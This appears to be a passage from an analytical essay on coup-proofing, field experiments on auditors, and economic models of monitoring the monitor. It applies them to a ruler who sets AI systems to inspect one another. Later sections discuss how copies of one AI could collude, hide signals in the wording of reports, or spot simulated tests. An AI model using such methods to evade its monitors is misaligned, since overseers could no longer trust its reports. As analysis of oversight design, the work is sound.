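One of the two main explanations of how a counterweight defeats a coup is that it makes the plot harder to organise. Powell (2012), in *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, expected counterbalancing to work this way, by making it harder for soldiers to coordinate. Commanders in a single army meet often without arousing suspicion, but the heads of rival forces rarely do.

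The other explanation is that the second force has its own reasons to resist. If the army takes power, it may disband the old ruler's guard or demote its officers, since an armed force that owed its position to him threatens the new government. The plotters can promise to leave the guard alone, but the guard has little reason to believe them.

De Bruin tested these explanations on sixteen coup attempts, twelve of which failed. The incentive to resist played a much more prominent part than trouble with coordination, according to *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, The Strategy Bridge's review of her 2020 book. In one of the book's cases, Kenya in 1982, air force rebels seized the radio station in Nairobi, and the General Service Unit, a paramilitary police force, helped the army defeat them.

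Sixteen cases are not many, and they may understate how often coordination problems stop coups, because a plot that fails for that reason often never becomes an attempt and so isn't counted. But if counterweights stopped many plots that early, rulers who have them should face fewer attempts, and De Bruin found no such drop. Her two results therefore support each other to some extent. Memoirs are weaker evidence, because an officer who waited to see who was winning has a strong reason to write later that he was defending the president.

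If De Bruin is right about the mechanism, the guard resists a coup because it expects to lose by it, so nobody has to verify the guard's loyalty. This works only if the two forces want different things, which in De Bruin's account happens over time as each develops its own interests. Two copies of one AI system would not have separate interests merely because a ruler had told one to watch the other. The ruler would have to give them separate interests and then check whether they had adopted them.

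A force that resists a coup may also start a civil war. De Bruin finds that coup attempts in general are not especially likely to lead to civil war, but that an armed counterweight makes escalation more likely. She compares two coups in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and one in 1965 that became a civil war.

### Why new forces provoke coups

It is odd that a counterweight should make coups less likely to succeed without making them rarer. A simple model in Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016), in *When to Expect a Coup D’État*, helps to explain it. Plotters compare life as it is with the expected value of a coup, which is

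p × B + (1 − p) × C

where p is the chance of success, B is what they gain if they win, and C is the (negative) value of failing. They act if this comes to more than what they have now.

A counterweight, a second force set to watch the army, is meant to make a coup less likely to succeed. But it also takes money and status away from the army, which leaves officers worse off if they do nothing. Suppose officers value a successful coup at 100, a failed one at −100 and their present position at 10. With an even chance of success, a coup is worth 0 to them, so they stay in barracks. The ruler then announces a new guard, and the value of their position drops to −10. The guard has not yet recruited anyone, so a coup is still worth 0 and is now the better choice. Once the guard is ready and the chance of success has fallen to 0.3, a coup is worth −40, and the officers are again better off staying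 in barracks.

The model fits the dangerous first year, but it also predicts that coup attempts will become rarer once the guard is established, and De Bruin does not find this. Perhaps plotters overrate their chances, or the army's resentment lasts longer than the model assumes.

The type of force seems to matter. De Bruin finds that new popular militias and new intelligence services raise the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, while new presidential guards and militarised police show no significant effect. Her case studies only partly agree. Sierra Leone and Cuba created paramilitary police and their rulers survived. Mali created a militia and Ghana a presidential guard, and both rulers fell to coups. The Ghanaian case therefore points to a danger in presidential guards that could easily go undetected in the statistics, because there are few new forces of any one type.

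Of the four types, an intelligence service most resembles an inspector, because it exists to find disloyalty and usually could not defeat the army. The result for intelligence services is therefore the most discouraging for a ruler who wants to add inspectors. It suggests that people under inspection may react to an inspector's arrival before he has found anything.

### Three million regressions

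Gassebner and colleagues took a more sceptical approach to the whole literature. Researchers had proposed about a hundred causes of coups, but each study controlled for a different set of other factors, and a result that appears with one set may disappear with another. Gassebner's team therefore tested 66 factors in over three million statistical models, using monthly data on 164 countries from 1952 to 2011. Each model included the factor being tested, up to three others, and the same seven standard variables, such as economic growth and the time since the last coup. The team counted a factor as robust if, averaged over all the models, at least 90 percent of the estimated distribution of its effect lay on the same side of zero.

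Gassebner and colleagues measured coup-proofing by the effective number of military organisations, a count that gives larger organisations more weight. In the models that compared countries within a region, this measure scored 51 percent, the lowest of any factor they tested in those models. A factor with no consistent direction would score 50 percent. In the models that followed each country over time, the measure scored 62 percent. Of the four earlier studies of coup-proofing they list, one found that it was associated with fewer coups, one found a more complicated relationship, and two found no reliable relationship.

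This result is mostly consistent with De Bruin's. Gassebner and colleagues studied only whether an attempt took place, and De Bruin also finds no benefit there. They did not test her main finding in the ruler's favour, that counterweights make attempts fail. Gutmann, one of the three, later reviewed her book and wrote that his research had left him "unimpressed with the ability of counterbalancing to prevent coups", which he called consistent with her findings. He also wanted to see whether her result on success would hold with other measures of counterbalancing. That seems a fair request, since the result rests largely on her own data.

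Gassebner and colleagues warn that a factor that fails their test may still matter, and a rough calculation supports them. Their data contain 465 coup attempts, or about one per country every twenty years, a chance of around 0.4 percent a month. In the regional models, the standard error on the effect of one more military organisation averages 0.07 percentage points. The effect would have to be about twice that, or a third of the usual monthly risk, to be distinguishable from zero in a typical model. Their count also mixes new forces with old ones, so it could hide the higher risk in a new force's first year.

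Harsh repression did prove robust, but it went with more coup attempts, although Gassebner and colleagues' own theory suggested that fear of punishment would deter plotters. Secure property rights went with fewer attempts, and they single these out as the only robust factor largely under a government's control. They suggest that there is less to gain by seizing power where the state respects property. In their model, a ruler may do better by reducing B than by hiring more people to keep p down.

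### Purges, transfers and divided secret police

None of the 66 factors measures the routine transfer of officers, so these models cannot test the kind of rotation that the Chinese Communist Party uses for its inspection teams. The nearest factor is purges, which was robust in both sets of models. One more purge was associated with a rise of about 0.45 percentage points in the monthly chance of a coup attempt, roughly doubling the usual risk. This could be because officers who expect to be purged attempt a coup first, or because rulers purge when they have already heard of a plot. In either case, the result is weak evidence about transfers that leave an officer's career intact.

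The main comparative work on secret police is historical. In *Dictators and Their Secret Police*, Sheena Chestnut Greitens examines Taiwan, South Korea and the Philippines under authoritarian rule. She argues that several competing agencies protect a dictator better against a coup, because none can seize power alone and each has a motive to report the others, but that a unified agency is better at watching the population, because its branches share what they know. She also argues that divided agencies tend to be more violent towards civilians, partly because poor information leaves them unable to tell opponents from bystanders, and partly because they compete to look zealous.

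De Bruin credits this work and Caitlin Talmadge's research on armies with showing that measures against coups can weaken armies in battle and give security forces reasons to repress civilians. She wrote her own book to find out whether the measures at least prevented coups. The loss of information may be the most serious of these harms for mutual inspection. Competing inspectors will keep things from one another, and evidence that would be damning if combined may stay in separate files.

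### Frightened rulers build more guards

The hardest problem for all these studies is that rulers do not create counterweights at random. A ruler who hears rumours of a plot may create a guard, and if the plot then goes ahead, it will look in the data as if the guard provoked the coup. De Bruin argues that new forces do cause coup attempts, but according to The Strategy Bridge, she acknowledges that her data cannot rule out this alternative explanation.

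Rulers have reason to act on dangers that never materialise. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, argue that leaders liberalise when the masses are the greater threat and become more autocratic when the elite is. To test this, they first estimate the risk of a coup or revolution from factors such as the leader's health, which lets them include threats that came to nothing. If they are right, counterweights will be more common in states where coups are more likely. A comparison with other states could then show no effect even where counterweights prevent many attempts.

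The timing of these divisions also makes the statistics harder to interpret. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) examines how dictators divide their forces without provoking the army to retaliate, and how failed coups affect their chances of doing so. A ruler who has just defeated a coup may find it easy to create a new guard because the officers who would have objected are in prison. But countries with a recent coup are also more likely to have another. Researchers can adjust for past coups, but not for what a ruler's informers have recently told him.

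De Bruin's finding on coup success has a similar weakness, which may make counterbalancing look more effective than it is. Only a fairly secure ruler may be able to build a rival force, and such a ruler might have defeated the coup without it. She checked whether military strength could explain her result and found that it was only weakly related to counterbalancing or to the success of coups. But an army's strength is different from a ruler's control over it, which is much harder to measure.

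### Plots and betrayals that never enter the data

Powell and Thyne (2011) compiled the list of coups that Gassebner and colleagues used, and they count only attempts that are illegal and "overt". The list therefore omits plots that the secret police end by arresting the plotters before they act, like the CIA-backed plot that Iraqi intelligence penetrated in 1996. As a result, an inspector who is good at stopping plots may look useless in the statistics, particularly if his ruler faces more plots than most.

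A dataset's definition of a coup can also hide betrayals. One older dataset that Powell and Thyne compare with theirs counts only coups by the regular armed forces, so it would leave out a presidential guard's overthrow of the president, even though that is the failure that worried Juvenal.

Researchers have begun to measure disloyalty that falls short of a coup. *Security force disloyalty in nonviolent and violent campaigns, 1970–2013* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset on security forces during campaigns against governments. The dataset should help with cases such as Romania, where the army mattered without taking power. But it covers times of open conflict, and a dishonest inspector can do most of his damage when conditions seem calm.

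Negligent and colluding inspectors probably exist in many of the 110 countries that De Bruin studied. A table of coups doesn't distinguish a country where two security services have agreed never to report each other from one where each reports the other's misconduct, because both show a zero for every year until someone attempts a coup.

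## Experiments on human auditors who were themselves audited

Researchers can measure negligence and collusion, which a list of coups does not show, by repeating an inspection soon afterwards and comparing the results. Economists have done this with factory chimneys, village roads and staff attendance. They also changed how some inspectors worked, or how likely an inspection was, in randomly chosen places, so any difference that followed was probably due to the change and not to the sort of people involved.

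### Factory auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered highly polluting factories to undergo a yearly environmental audit, because government inspections seemed to be failing. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who measures its waste water and chimney gases in three seasons of the year and reports to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Among other safeguards, the board can strike off auditors who file false reports, and no firm may audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

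The auditors, the factories and the board all told researchers that the audit reports were unreliable, and audit prices supported this. Factories said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the board to change the audit system for about half of 473 factories in 2009 and 2010. They assigned auditors to these factories at random and paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, always unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on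 how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also took surprise readings at factories still under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93 percent of factories met the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but 59 percent of the colleges' readings were above it. The auditors had put 73 percent of factories in a narrow band just below the limit, where the colleges found only 19 percent. The auditors seem to have made up figures that would pass without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, the compliance rate was 29 percentage points higher in the audits than in the colleges' readings.

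The new system reduced that gap by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 points. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported fewer passes at the factories where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest auditors. This is encouraging for a ruler, who may not need to find inspectors of the kind Glaucon imagined.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new system. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. The way the board enforced the limit probably explains this. It threatened closure or cut off power in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 percent where it was over ten times the limit. The estimate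 also depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group. It drops to 0.11 if the most extreme 1 percent of readings are capped, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

We can't tell which part of the package mattered most, because every factory in the reformed group got all of it. Reported pollution jumped in that group when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeat readings, auditors could take a higher fee and keep inventing figures. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring them business.

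If one reading in five is repeated and the draws are independent, an auditor who falsifies ten readings has only an 11 percent chance (0.8 to the tenth power) that none of them is repeated. At that rate, a ruler whose ten inspectors cover a thousand delegates would need 200 repeat inspections instead of another thousand. Duflo and colleagues regard repeat readings as a good substitute for planted tests here, because pollution varies naturally and nobody has to stage a fault.

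Duflo and colleagues describe no further check on the readings of the engineering colleges, which also did most of the final pollution survey. The colleges were auditors themselves, licensed for a more polluting class of factory that hires and pays them in the usual way. Their readings did not bunch just below the limit, which is one reassuring sign. Invented numbers often have a recognisable pattern, so a ruler can partly check an inspector without appointing another one, at least until the inspector learns to invent more realistic numbers. Duflo and colleagues warn that the results might fade in the longer run if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

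### Nurses in Udaipur

A monitoring scheme for nurses in the Udaipur district of Rajasthan failed even though its monitors seem to have been honest. A survey in 2002 and 2003 had found that village health centres there were closed 56 percent of the time, mostly because the nurse had not come to work. Seva Mandir, a local charity, agreed with the government to record attendance with tamper-proof time stamps. On monitored days the nurse had to stamp and sign a register three times. The health administration would dock the pay of nurses who missed more than half of those days and suspend them for a repeat offence.

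Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster evaluated the scheme in *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (2008) by sending other staff on unannounced visits. Seva Mandir monitored nurses on Mondays at 33 randomly chosen centres out of the 72 that had a single nurse. From May to October 2006, the monitored nurses were present on 59 percent of Mondays and the others on 30 percent. From November to the following June, both figures were 43 percent, and by July the monitored nurses were less likely than the others to be at work. In a parallel experiment at 28 centres with two nurses, the improvement lasted longer but had also disappeared by the end.

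The registers showed a rise in "exempt days", not in unexcused absences. A nurse could claim an exempt day for meetings, surveys or vaccination work, and officials at the larger health centre above hers were supposed to verify the claim. Official meetings had not become more frequent, and the officials would not show the researchers their list of exemptions. Some nurses also broke their time-stamping machines, since nobody could monitor them until they got new ones. A few machines looked as if someone had thrown them at a wall. Seva Mandir sent the district's chief medical officer graphs of the growing number of exempt days, but very few nurses were punished in the later months.

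Banerjee and colleagues think the health officials found it easier to undermine the scheme than to cancel it. The head of the district had proposed it, so they could hardly refuse, but they were the ones who had to face angry nurses. By accepting the nurses' excuses, they obeyed the rules on paper and left the head of the district no grounds for disciplining anyone. Villagers might have complained, but most had given up on public clinics, and the number of patients did not rise even when the nurses' attendance doubled.

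*Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India*, J-PAL's summary of its own study, concludes that such incentives quickly fail if supervisors have any discretion over how to apply them. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one district, and a rule without exemptions would have punished nurses who really were out vaccinating children. But Seva Mandir had already tried similar monitoring and incentives in schools it ran itself, and teacher absence fell by half. This suggests the main problem in Udaipur was the officials who decided what to do with the records.

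### Government auditors and villagers in Java

Instead of trusting officials, the people who benefit from a project can inspect it themselves. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) compared this approach with government audits in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. The government's audit agency normally checked about 4 percent of such projects. Olken arranged for some randomly chosen villages to be told before building began that they would certainly be audited and that the auditors would read out their findings at a village meeting. Separately, he had hundreds of invitations sent out in some villages for the meetings where project officials account for the money, and in others he attached an anonymous comment form to the invitations.

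To find out how much money was missing, Olken sent engineers to dig holes in the finished roads and estimate how much sand, rock and gravel the roads contained. He used other surveys to find local prices and wages. He also had four short roads built under close watch to learn how much material is lost without theft. He then compared the estimated cost of each village's road with what the village claimed to have spent.

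In villages where an audit was certain, 19 percent of the spending on roads was missing, compared with about 28 percent in the other villages. Inviting more villagers to the meetings raised attendance by about 40 percent but had little effect on the total amount missing. It did reduce missing wages, probably because workers had a personal reason to check their pay, while no individual had much to gain from counting truckloads of gravel. Comment forms helped only when schools handed them out, which kept the village government from steering them to its supporters.

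Olken also compared the auditors' marks with his engineers' findings. Less money was missing in villages where the auditors gave better marks for record-keeping, so they were not simply selling good reports. But their marks for the physical state of the road had no clear relation to the missing money. The auditors found problems in 90 percent of villages, but these were mostly procedural faults such as a missing receipt, which is suspicious but does not prove theft. This may be why so much money still disappeared when an audit was certain. Officials under audit also gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives, which the auditors did not look into.

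The audits worked best where the village head faced an election within two years. Olken estimates that only about 6 percent of the money went missing in those villages. Election dates were not random, so this comparison is weaker than his main one, but it suggests that an audit is more useful when someone outside the hierarchy can act on what it finds.

In *Monitoring Corruption*, a working paper that builds on Olken's experiment, Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) find instead that involving villagers greatly reduced missing spending where there was no audit, but not where there was one. In their view, people stop watching when they believe a competent authority is doing it for them. This result comes from dividing Olken's villages into smaller groups, so it needs a fresh test. If it holds, a ruler who adds an official inspector may lose some of the informal monitoring she already had.

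### Rotation in the laboratory

Bribery requires some trust, because no court will make an official deliver what a firm has bribed her to do. Suppose a firm pays an official 10 for a favour that is worth 30 to the firm, and the risk of doing it is as bad for the official as losing 4. If they will never meet again, the official does best to keep the 10 and do nothing, and a firm that foresees this won't pay. If they meet every month, an official who keeps her side of the bargain gains 6 each time, which soon adds up to more than the single 10 she could get by cheating.

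The German federal government regularly rotates staff as a precaution against corruption. Abbink (2004), in *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*, used a laboratory bribery game to test whether this helps. Some bribers and officials stayed in the same pairs throughout, while others changed partners at random every round. Rotation significantly reduced the size of the bribes and the number of inefficient decisions that officials made because of them.

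Later experiments mostly had similar results. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) found that officials in both countries were less likely to return the favour when the bribe came from a stranger. Germans playing the firms expected this and offered bribes less often. In *Committed to reciprocate on a bribe or blow the whistle* (2021), where the officials had committed to returning favours, rotation did not change how many firms offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer inefficient decisions. Rotation therefore seems to reduce the harm from bribery more reliably than it discourages people from offering bribes.

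This result may not hold outside the laboratory. Gujarat's three-year limit was already a form of rotation, and auditors there still invented figures. A lenient auditor who had to leave one factory could use his reputation to get hired by the next. Rotation is unlikely to help much if the people under inspection choose the new inspector.

### Teachers who report their colleagues

Mutual inspection has an advantage over the other arrangements because colleagues often know things that no visiting auditor could find out. Fiorin (2021), in *Reporting Peers’ Wrongdoing*, studied whether people will pass on what they know. In a confidential telephone survey, he asked 2,040 employees at 151 Afghan schools which colleagues had been absent. Unannounced visits a few months earlier had found about 18 percent of staff missing, so many respondents probably had someone to report.

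Fiorin randomly assigned some employees to earn a reward for each absent colleague they named, and others to earn nothing. Also at random, some heard that the education ministry might receive their reports and punish the absentees, while others had a guarantee that it would not. The table gives the share of employees in each group who reported a recent absence.

| | No reward | Reward |
|---|---|---|
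| Ministry might punish the absentee | 15.2% | 10.4% |
| Ministry would never see the report | 6.4% | 12.1% |

Paying employees increased reports that could do no harm but reduced those that might get a colleague punished. In later interviews, 42 percent of employees thought it was wrong to report a colleague without payment, and 69 percent thought it was wrong to do so for a reward. Fiorin concludes that many people will inform on a colleague for the sake of the pupils but are ashamed to do it for money. This seems the best explanation, since rewards of the same size worked well when nobody could be harmed.

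The reports were fairly accurate. Employees who were absent when auditors visited were three times as likely to be named as those who were present, and rewards did not make the reports less accurate. Employees who were offered no reward were more than twice as likely to report a colleague when they thought the ministry might act. But even then about 85 percent named nobody, and three quarters of all respondents thought reporting a colleague might get them into trouble. A ruler who relies on colleagues to inspect one another should therefore expect to miss a lot, and a lack of reports from a department is weak evidence that nothing is wrong there.

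Pay made auditors in Gujarat more honest but made Afghan teachers less willing to speak. The Gujarat bonus rewarded accuracy, whether the result was good or bad for the factory, and auditors were assigned to factories at random, so they had no reason to care about them. The Afghan teachers were rewarded only for accusations, and the people they accused were colleagues they saw every day. A reward for accurate attendance records might have worked better, but Fiorin did not test one.

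### An honest authority outside the chain

In the experiments that worked, people outside the chain wanted the truth, had some power to get it and stood to gain nothing from a false report. The researchers in Gujarat made the random assignments, raised the money for the fees and received the repeat readings directly from the colleges. They had the backing of a court that had ordered the audits and a board that punished the worst polluters. Olken measured the roads with his own engineers, and Fiorin controlled who would see the teachers' answers. In the laboratory, the experimenter made sure that the partners really changed.

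The health officials in Udaipur did stand to gain, since false excuses spared them a fight with the nurses. But Udaipur is only one case, and it differed from the others in several ways. No researcher has run the proper test, which would randomly assign honest authorities to some inspectors and dishonest ones to others. The experiments therefore give good evidence that an honest authority can get much more truthful reports from inspectors while rechecking only a fraction of their work, but almost no evidence that inspectors can keep the authority itself honest.

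An experiment can also end before the people being monitored find a way around the monitoring. If Banerjee and colleagues had stopped counting in October 2006, they would have reported that monitoring doubled the nurses' attendance. The Gujarat experiment lasted two years, and inspectors in a regime meant to last for centuries would have far longer to find a loophole like the nurses' exempt days.

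## Economic models of monitoring the monitor

The field experiments relied on an honest authority to pay the inspectors and recheck their work. Economists have also studied, mostly using theoretical models, how much a ruler could achieve if every inspector cared only about himself. The assumptions in these models are explicit, so we can see where each model still relies on somebody's honesty.

### The true game

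Hurwicz starts from the way economists describe an institution, as a game whose rules set out the moves each player may make and their results. Some economists call a Nash equilibrium of such a game self-enforcing, because no player can gain by changing only his own choice. Hurwicz disagrees, because they assume that players consider only the moves the rules allow and that somebody will deliver the promised results.

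A ruler might let an inspector choose between a quick inspection and a thorough one, and set his pay so that he prefers the thorough one. Thorough inspection is then an equilibrium of the game the rules describe. But the inspector can also stay at home and invent the figures, as many auditors in Gujarat seem to have done. Hurwicz called the game that includes such illegal moves the "true game", and considered rules successfully enforced when its illegal moves are less attractive than its legal ones. He thought it too demanding to require this no matter what the other players do, since even a law-abiding person may lose by staying honest when everyone else cheats.

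On this view, an inspector needs no further inspector if honest inspection is his best move in the true game, which includes illegal moves. The ruler therefore has to know what the illegal moves are. She could probably list most of those open to a customs officer, but she would have more trouble listing those open to an AI inspector that understands the regime's computers better than she does.

### Four ways to end the chain, without voters

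Hurwicz describes four ways in which a chain of guardians can end. He was thinking mainly of democracies, and some of the four work much less well in a regime without voters.

Physical devices depend least on who governs. Hurwicz mentions spikes that slash the tyres of cars leaving a parking lot the wrong way, and tribes in Washington state that punished people by leaving them on an island with no boat. Spikes work the same way under any government, but they respond only to a car's direction, and few kinds of disloyalty are so easy to detect mechanically. Somebody also has to install the device and stop others from removing it.

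He put more hope in "intervenors", officials whose ethics rule out corruption and who have enough power, money or respect to discourage it in those below them. He thought they existed but were rare, and gave certain judges as an example. An autocracy can have such officials too, but its ruler may not want them, because a judge who would never take a bribe may also refuse to jail her critics. The ruler would like inspectors who are scrupulous only about her interests. Few humans are like that, but she may hope to build an AI system that is.

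In the third case, the supervisors of corrupt officials hold elected office. Voters suffer from the corruption and can remove the supervisors, who therefore have a reason to act even if they have no principles. Without elections, only the ruler has both the motive and the power to dismiss a bad supervisor, and she lacks the knowledge that millions of voters gain from dealing with officials every day. She could invite complaints, as many autocrats have done, but in a fully automated regime an AI system would read them first.

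The last of the four is a circle. Guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3. This needs no voters, but Hurwicz adds the condition that watching someone succeeds in making him truthful, which is most of what the ruler wanted to know. Suppose the treasure is worth 90 and the guards agree to steal it and take 30 each. None of them gains by reporting the others unless somebody outside the circle will pay him more than 30. If all three are honest, on the other hand, a guard who steals alone will be caught. Both outcomes are stable, and nothing about the circle determines which one the ruler gets. (Computer scientists have worked out how many traitors a larger group can contain.)

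Economists use similar reasoning to explain why countries with similar laws can differ widely in corruption. According to the argument in Mishra's (2004) survey of the field, *Corruption*, people who expect others to be corrupt also expect a lower risk of getting caught, so more of them become corrupt.

Hurwicz also gives an example in which selfish officials ended a chain without voters or intervenors. Members of an unnamed agency took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share further up. Unelected higher judicial officials set up a sting that led to arrests. He thinks they did so because it advanced their careers and protected them from blame. The same could happen in an autocracy if somebody above the officials rewards them for finding the truth. Stalin's police chiefs also rose by exposing their predecessors, but Stalin rewarded them for making accusations rather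 than for finding the truth.

### Inspectors who bribe inspectors

*Notes on bribery and the control of corruption* (Basu, Bhattacharya and Mishra, 1992) models bribery with the regress included. Earlier models had ignored it. An auditor bargaining over a bribe has to consider that someone may catch him taking it, and that he would then be bargaining over a similar bribe, this time as the one paying.

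*Hierarchies, Incentives and Collusion in a Model of Enforcement* (Mishra, 2000) compares different arrangements of corrupt inspectors. A firm can gain B by breaking the law. An inspector catches it with probability p, and the fine is f. If the inspector is honest, the firm obeys the law whenever pf is greater than B. If he is corrupt, the firm bribes him to keep quiet and they split the fine it avoids, so the bribe is f/2. The fine must then exceed 2B/p, instead of B/p, to make the firm obey the law. Corruption weakens deterrence but does not eliminate it, because a larger fine also means a larger bribe.

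For example, suppose a firm gains 9 by breaking the law, has a one-half chance of being caught, and faces a fine of 30. With an honest inspector, it expects to pay 15, which is more than it gains, so it obeys. With a corrupt inspector, it expects to pay only 7.5, so it breaks the law.

A second inspector can deter the firm even if he is just as corrupt and nobody monitors him. Half the time he catches the first inspector taking the bribe and could have him fined 30 as well, but he accepts 15 to say nothing. The first inspector therefore expects any bribe to cost him 7.5 and won't take less than that. The firm will pay up to 30, so they settle halfway, at 18.75. This raises the firm's expected loss to about 9.4, which is more than its gain of 9, so it obeys the law.

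With the same numbers, a third corrupt inspector raises the firm's bribe to about 19.7, and an endless chain of them raises it to 20. (If q is the chance of being caught at each level, the bribe b settles where b = (f + qb)/2, which gives b = f/(2 − q).) In this model, most of the benefit comes from the first additional inspector, and the bribe never reaches the 30 that an honest inspector would have made the firm pay.

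A heavier penalty for inspectors can make the first inspector honest. Suppose the second inspector could have him fined 140. The first would then pay 70 if caught, or 35 on average, which is more than the firm would pay to avoid a fine of 30. No bribe suits both the firm and the first inspector, so he reports the firm. Mishra calls this hiring a thief to catch a thief.

The model works only if a court would fine the first inspector 140 once the second reported him. The second inspector can sell his silence only because both expect the court to impose that fine. The model therefore still needs an honest court, even though it doesn't need honest inspectors, and a corrupt court would bring the regress back.

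Mishra also considers two inspectors who can each catch the same firm but do not watch each other. With the fine still at 30, a single inspector would need a reward of 30 for reporting the firm to turn down its bribe. If a second inspector has a 50% chance of catching the firm after the first lets it off, a reward of just over 18 is enough, because the firm will pay less for the first inspector's silence when the second may still catch it. In his model, overlapping inspectors tend to produce less corruption than layered ones, though they don't always leave society better off, partly because of the effort involved. He assumes that the two inspectors do not collude, which is a strong assumption for two copies of one AI system.

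In Mishra's model, an inspector who lives on bribes and rewards earns them only when he catches somebody. If a bribe brings him 15 and he values the effort needed for certain detection at 3, inspecting is worthwhile for him only if at least one firm in five is guilty. When fewer are guilty, he stops looking, and firms start breaking the law again. Crime therefore never falls to zero in this model. For the same reason, a ruler whose delegates were all loyal could end up with inspectors who had stopped paying attention.

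### Rahman's secret orders

A ruler can give inspectors a reason to inspect by sometimes planting something for them to find. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2010) gives the example of Ann, who owns a restaurant and hires Bob to check the till against the bills every night. If Ann pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting none, Bob will give that report without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie but also no reason to count. Instead, Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none, so he has to count the money to know which report will get him paid.

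In the formal version, a worker can work or shirk, and a monitor can find out which by making an effort that costs the monitor 1. The ruler secretly orders the worker to work with probability m and to shirk with probability 1 − m. She pays the monitor only when his report matches her order. He then gets 1/m for reporting work and 1/(1 − m) for reporting shirking. If m is 0.95, these payments are about 1.05 and 20.

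If the monitor makes the effort, his report always matches the order. He earns 1.05 with probability 0.95 and 20 with probability 0.05, which averages 2. If he rests, he has to guess. Always reporting work earns him 1 on average, as does always reporting shirking, and the effort he saves is worth another 1. His total is again 2, so he is indifferent between monitoring and resting. Rahman accepts indifference because the monitor loses nothing by obeying. A cautious ruler can make monitoring the better choice by multiplying both payments by a number k greater than 1, so that monitoring brings 2k and resting brings 1 + k. The table shows the monitor's average payoff at the original payments and with both payments 10 percent higher.

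| What the monitor does | Original payments | Payments 10% higher |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors and reports truthfully | 2 | 2.2 |
| Rests and always reports work | 2 | 2.1 |
| Rests and always reports shirking | 2 | 2.1 |
| Rests after the worker has told him the order | 3 | 3.2 |

Planted tests of this kind are common. Rahman mentions American airport inspectors, whose employer adds images of bombs to their X-ray screens, and government investigators who smuggled nuclear materials across the US border to test the patrols. Police departments have dropped wallets of marked money near officers to see whether the officers would hand them in. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, workers who judge the quality of images occasionally get one whose quality is already known. These examples show that the method is practical, but not that it works as well as in the model.

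A planted fault reduces output, because a worker who shirks on orders produces nothing. Rahman suggests ordering something harmless instead, such as a change in the colour of the worker's socks. A monitor who reports the change must have looked at the worker, but once he learns that he is paid for noticing socks, he may stop looking at the work, so the test has to require the same kind of attention as finding a real fault.

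Rarer tests also require larger payments. If the ruler orders shirking only once in a hundred times, she pays the monitor 100 for catching it, and if she orders it once in a thousand, she pays 1,000. The average cost doesn't change, but the monitor must believe that the ruler can and will pay such a large sum. In return, she can make both shirking and checking arbitrarily rare. If the monitor checks one day in ten, for instance, she pays the worker 10 each time the monitor finds him working as ordered.

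Under this contract, the monitor can lose his wage for reporting real disloyalty. If a waiter steals from the till on a night when Ann took nothing, Bob reports the mismatch and isn't paid. This doesn't happen in Rahman's equilibrium, because the workers obey. But suppose one worker in ten disobeys an order to work. Monitoring then brings the monitor 1.9k on average instead of 2k, so the ruler must raise the original payments by more than about 11 percent to make monitoring worthwhile for him. She could instead pay him for finding real disobedience, but she would need another way to confirm it, because he could invent it.

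Rahman also proves a more general result, that the regress ends without a second monitor if the first has only finitely many options. Suppose a monitor who should read a hundred pages finds a shortcut that no test can tell apart from reading them all, whatever the workers do. The shortcut must then catch the workers' faults as well as full reading does, so the ruler can let him use it. The same argument applies if he finds a shortcut to the shortcut. Because his options are finite, he must eventually reach one from which no profitable and undetectable shortcut remains.

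The condition "whatever the workers do" is hard for a ruler to meet. She can test an inspector by ordering a delegate to falsify a tax return, but she can't safely order one to launch a real coup. She therefore can't fully stage the only situation that distinguishes an honest inspector from one that would catch every fault except a coup. She could simulate a coup, but the test would work only if the inspector found the simulation convincing.

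### When the worker tells the monitor

The contract fails if the worker tells the monitor his order. The monitor can then rest and still report correctly, which is worth 3 to him instead of 2, and a worker told to work can shirk and still get paid. The ruler sees perfect reports. Rahman replies that nothing obliges either of them to share or believe the information, so keeping it to themselves is still an equilibrium. That defence is weak when both gain by talking, particularly if they meet every day.

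Copies of one AI system might reach many tacit understandings by reasoning alike, but if the ruler shows the result of a random draw only to the delegate, the other copy cannot work it out that way. The delegate would have to send a signal, which it could hide in its ordinary work, for example in the wording of a report. The ruler would therefore have to control everything that passes between them.

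The ruler could also plant offers to collude by instructing a delegate to reveal its order to the inspector, then seeing whether the inspector reports the approach. Rahman cites a similar practice in New York, where internal investigators instructed honest police officers to join corrupt groups. There were few such officers, but their presence meant that no officer could be sure which colleagues would keep quiet.

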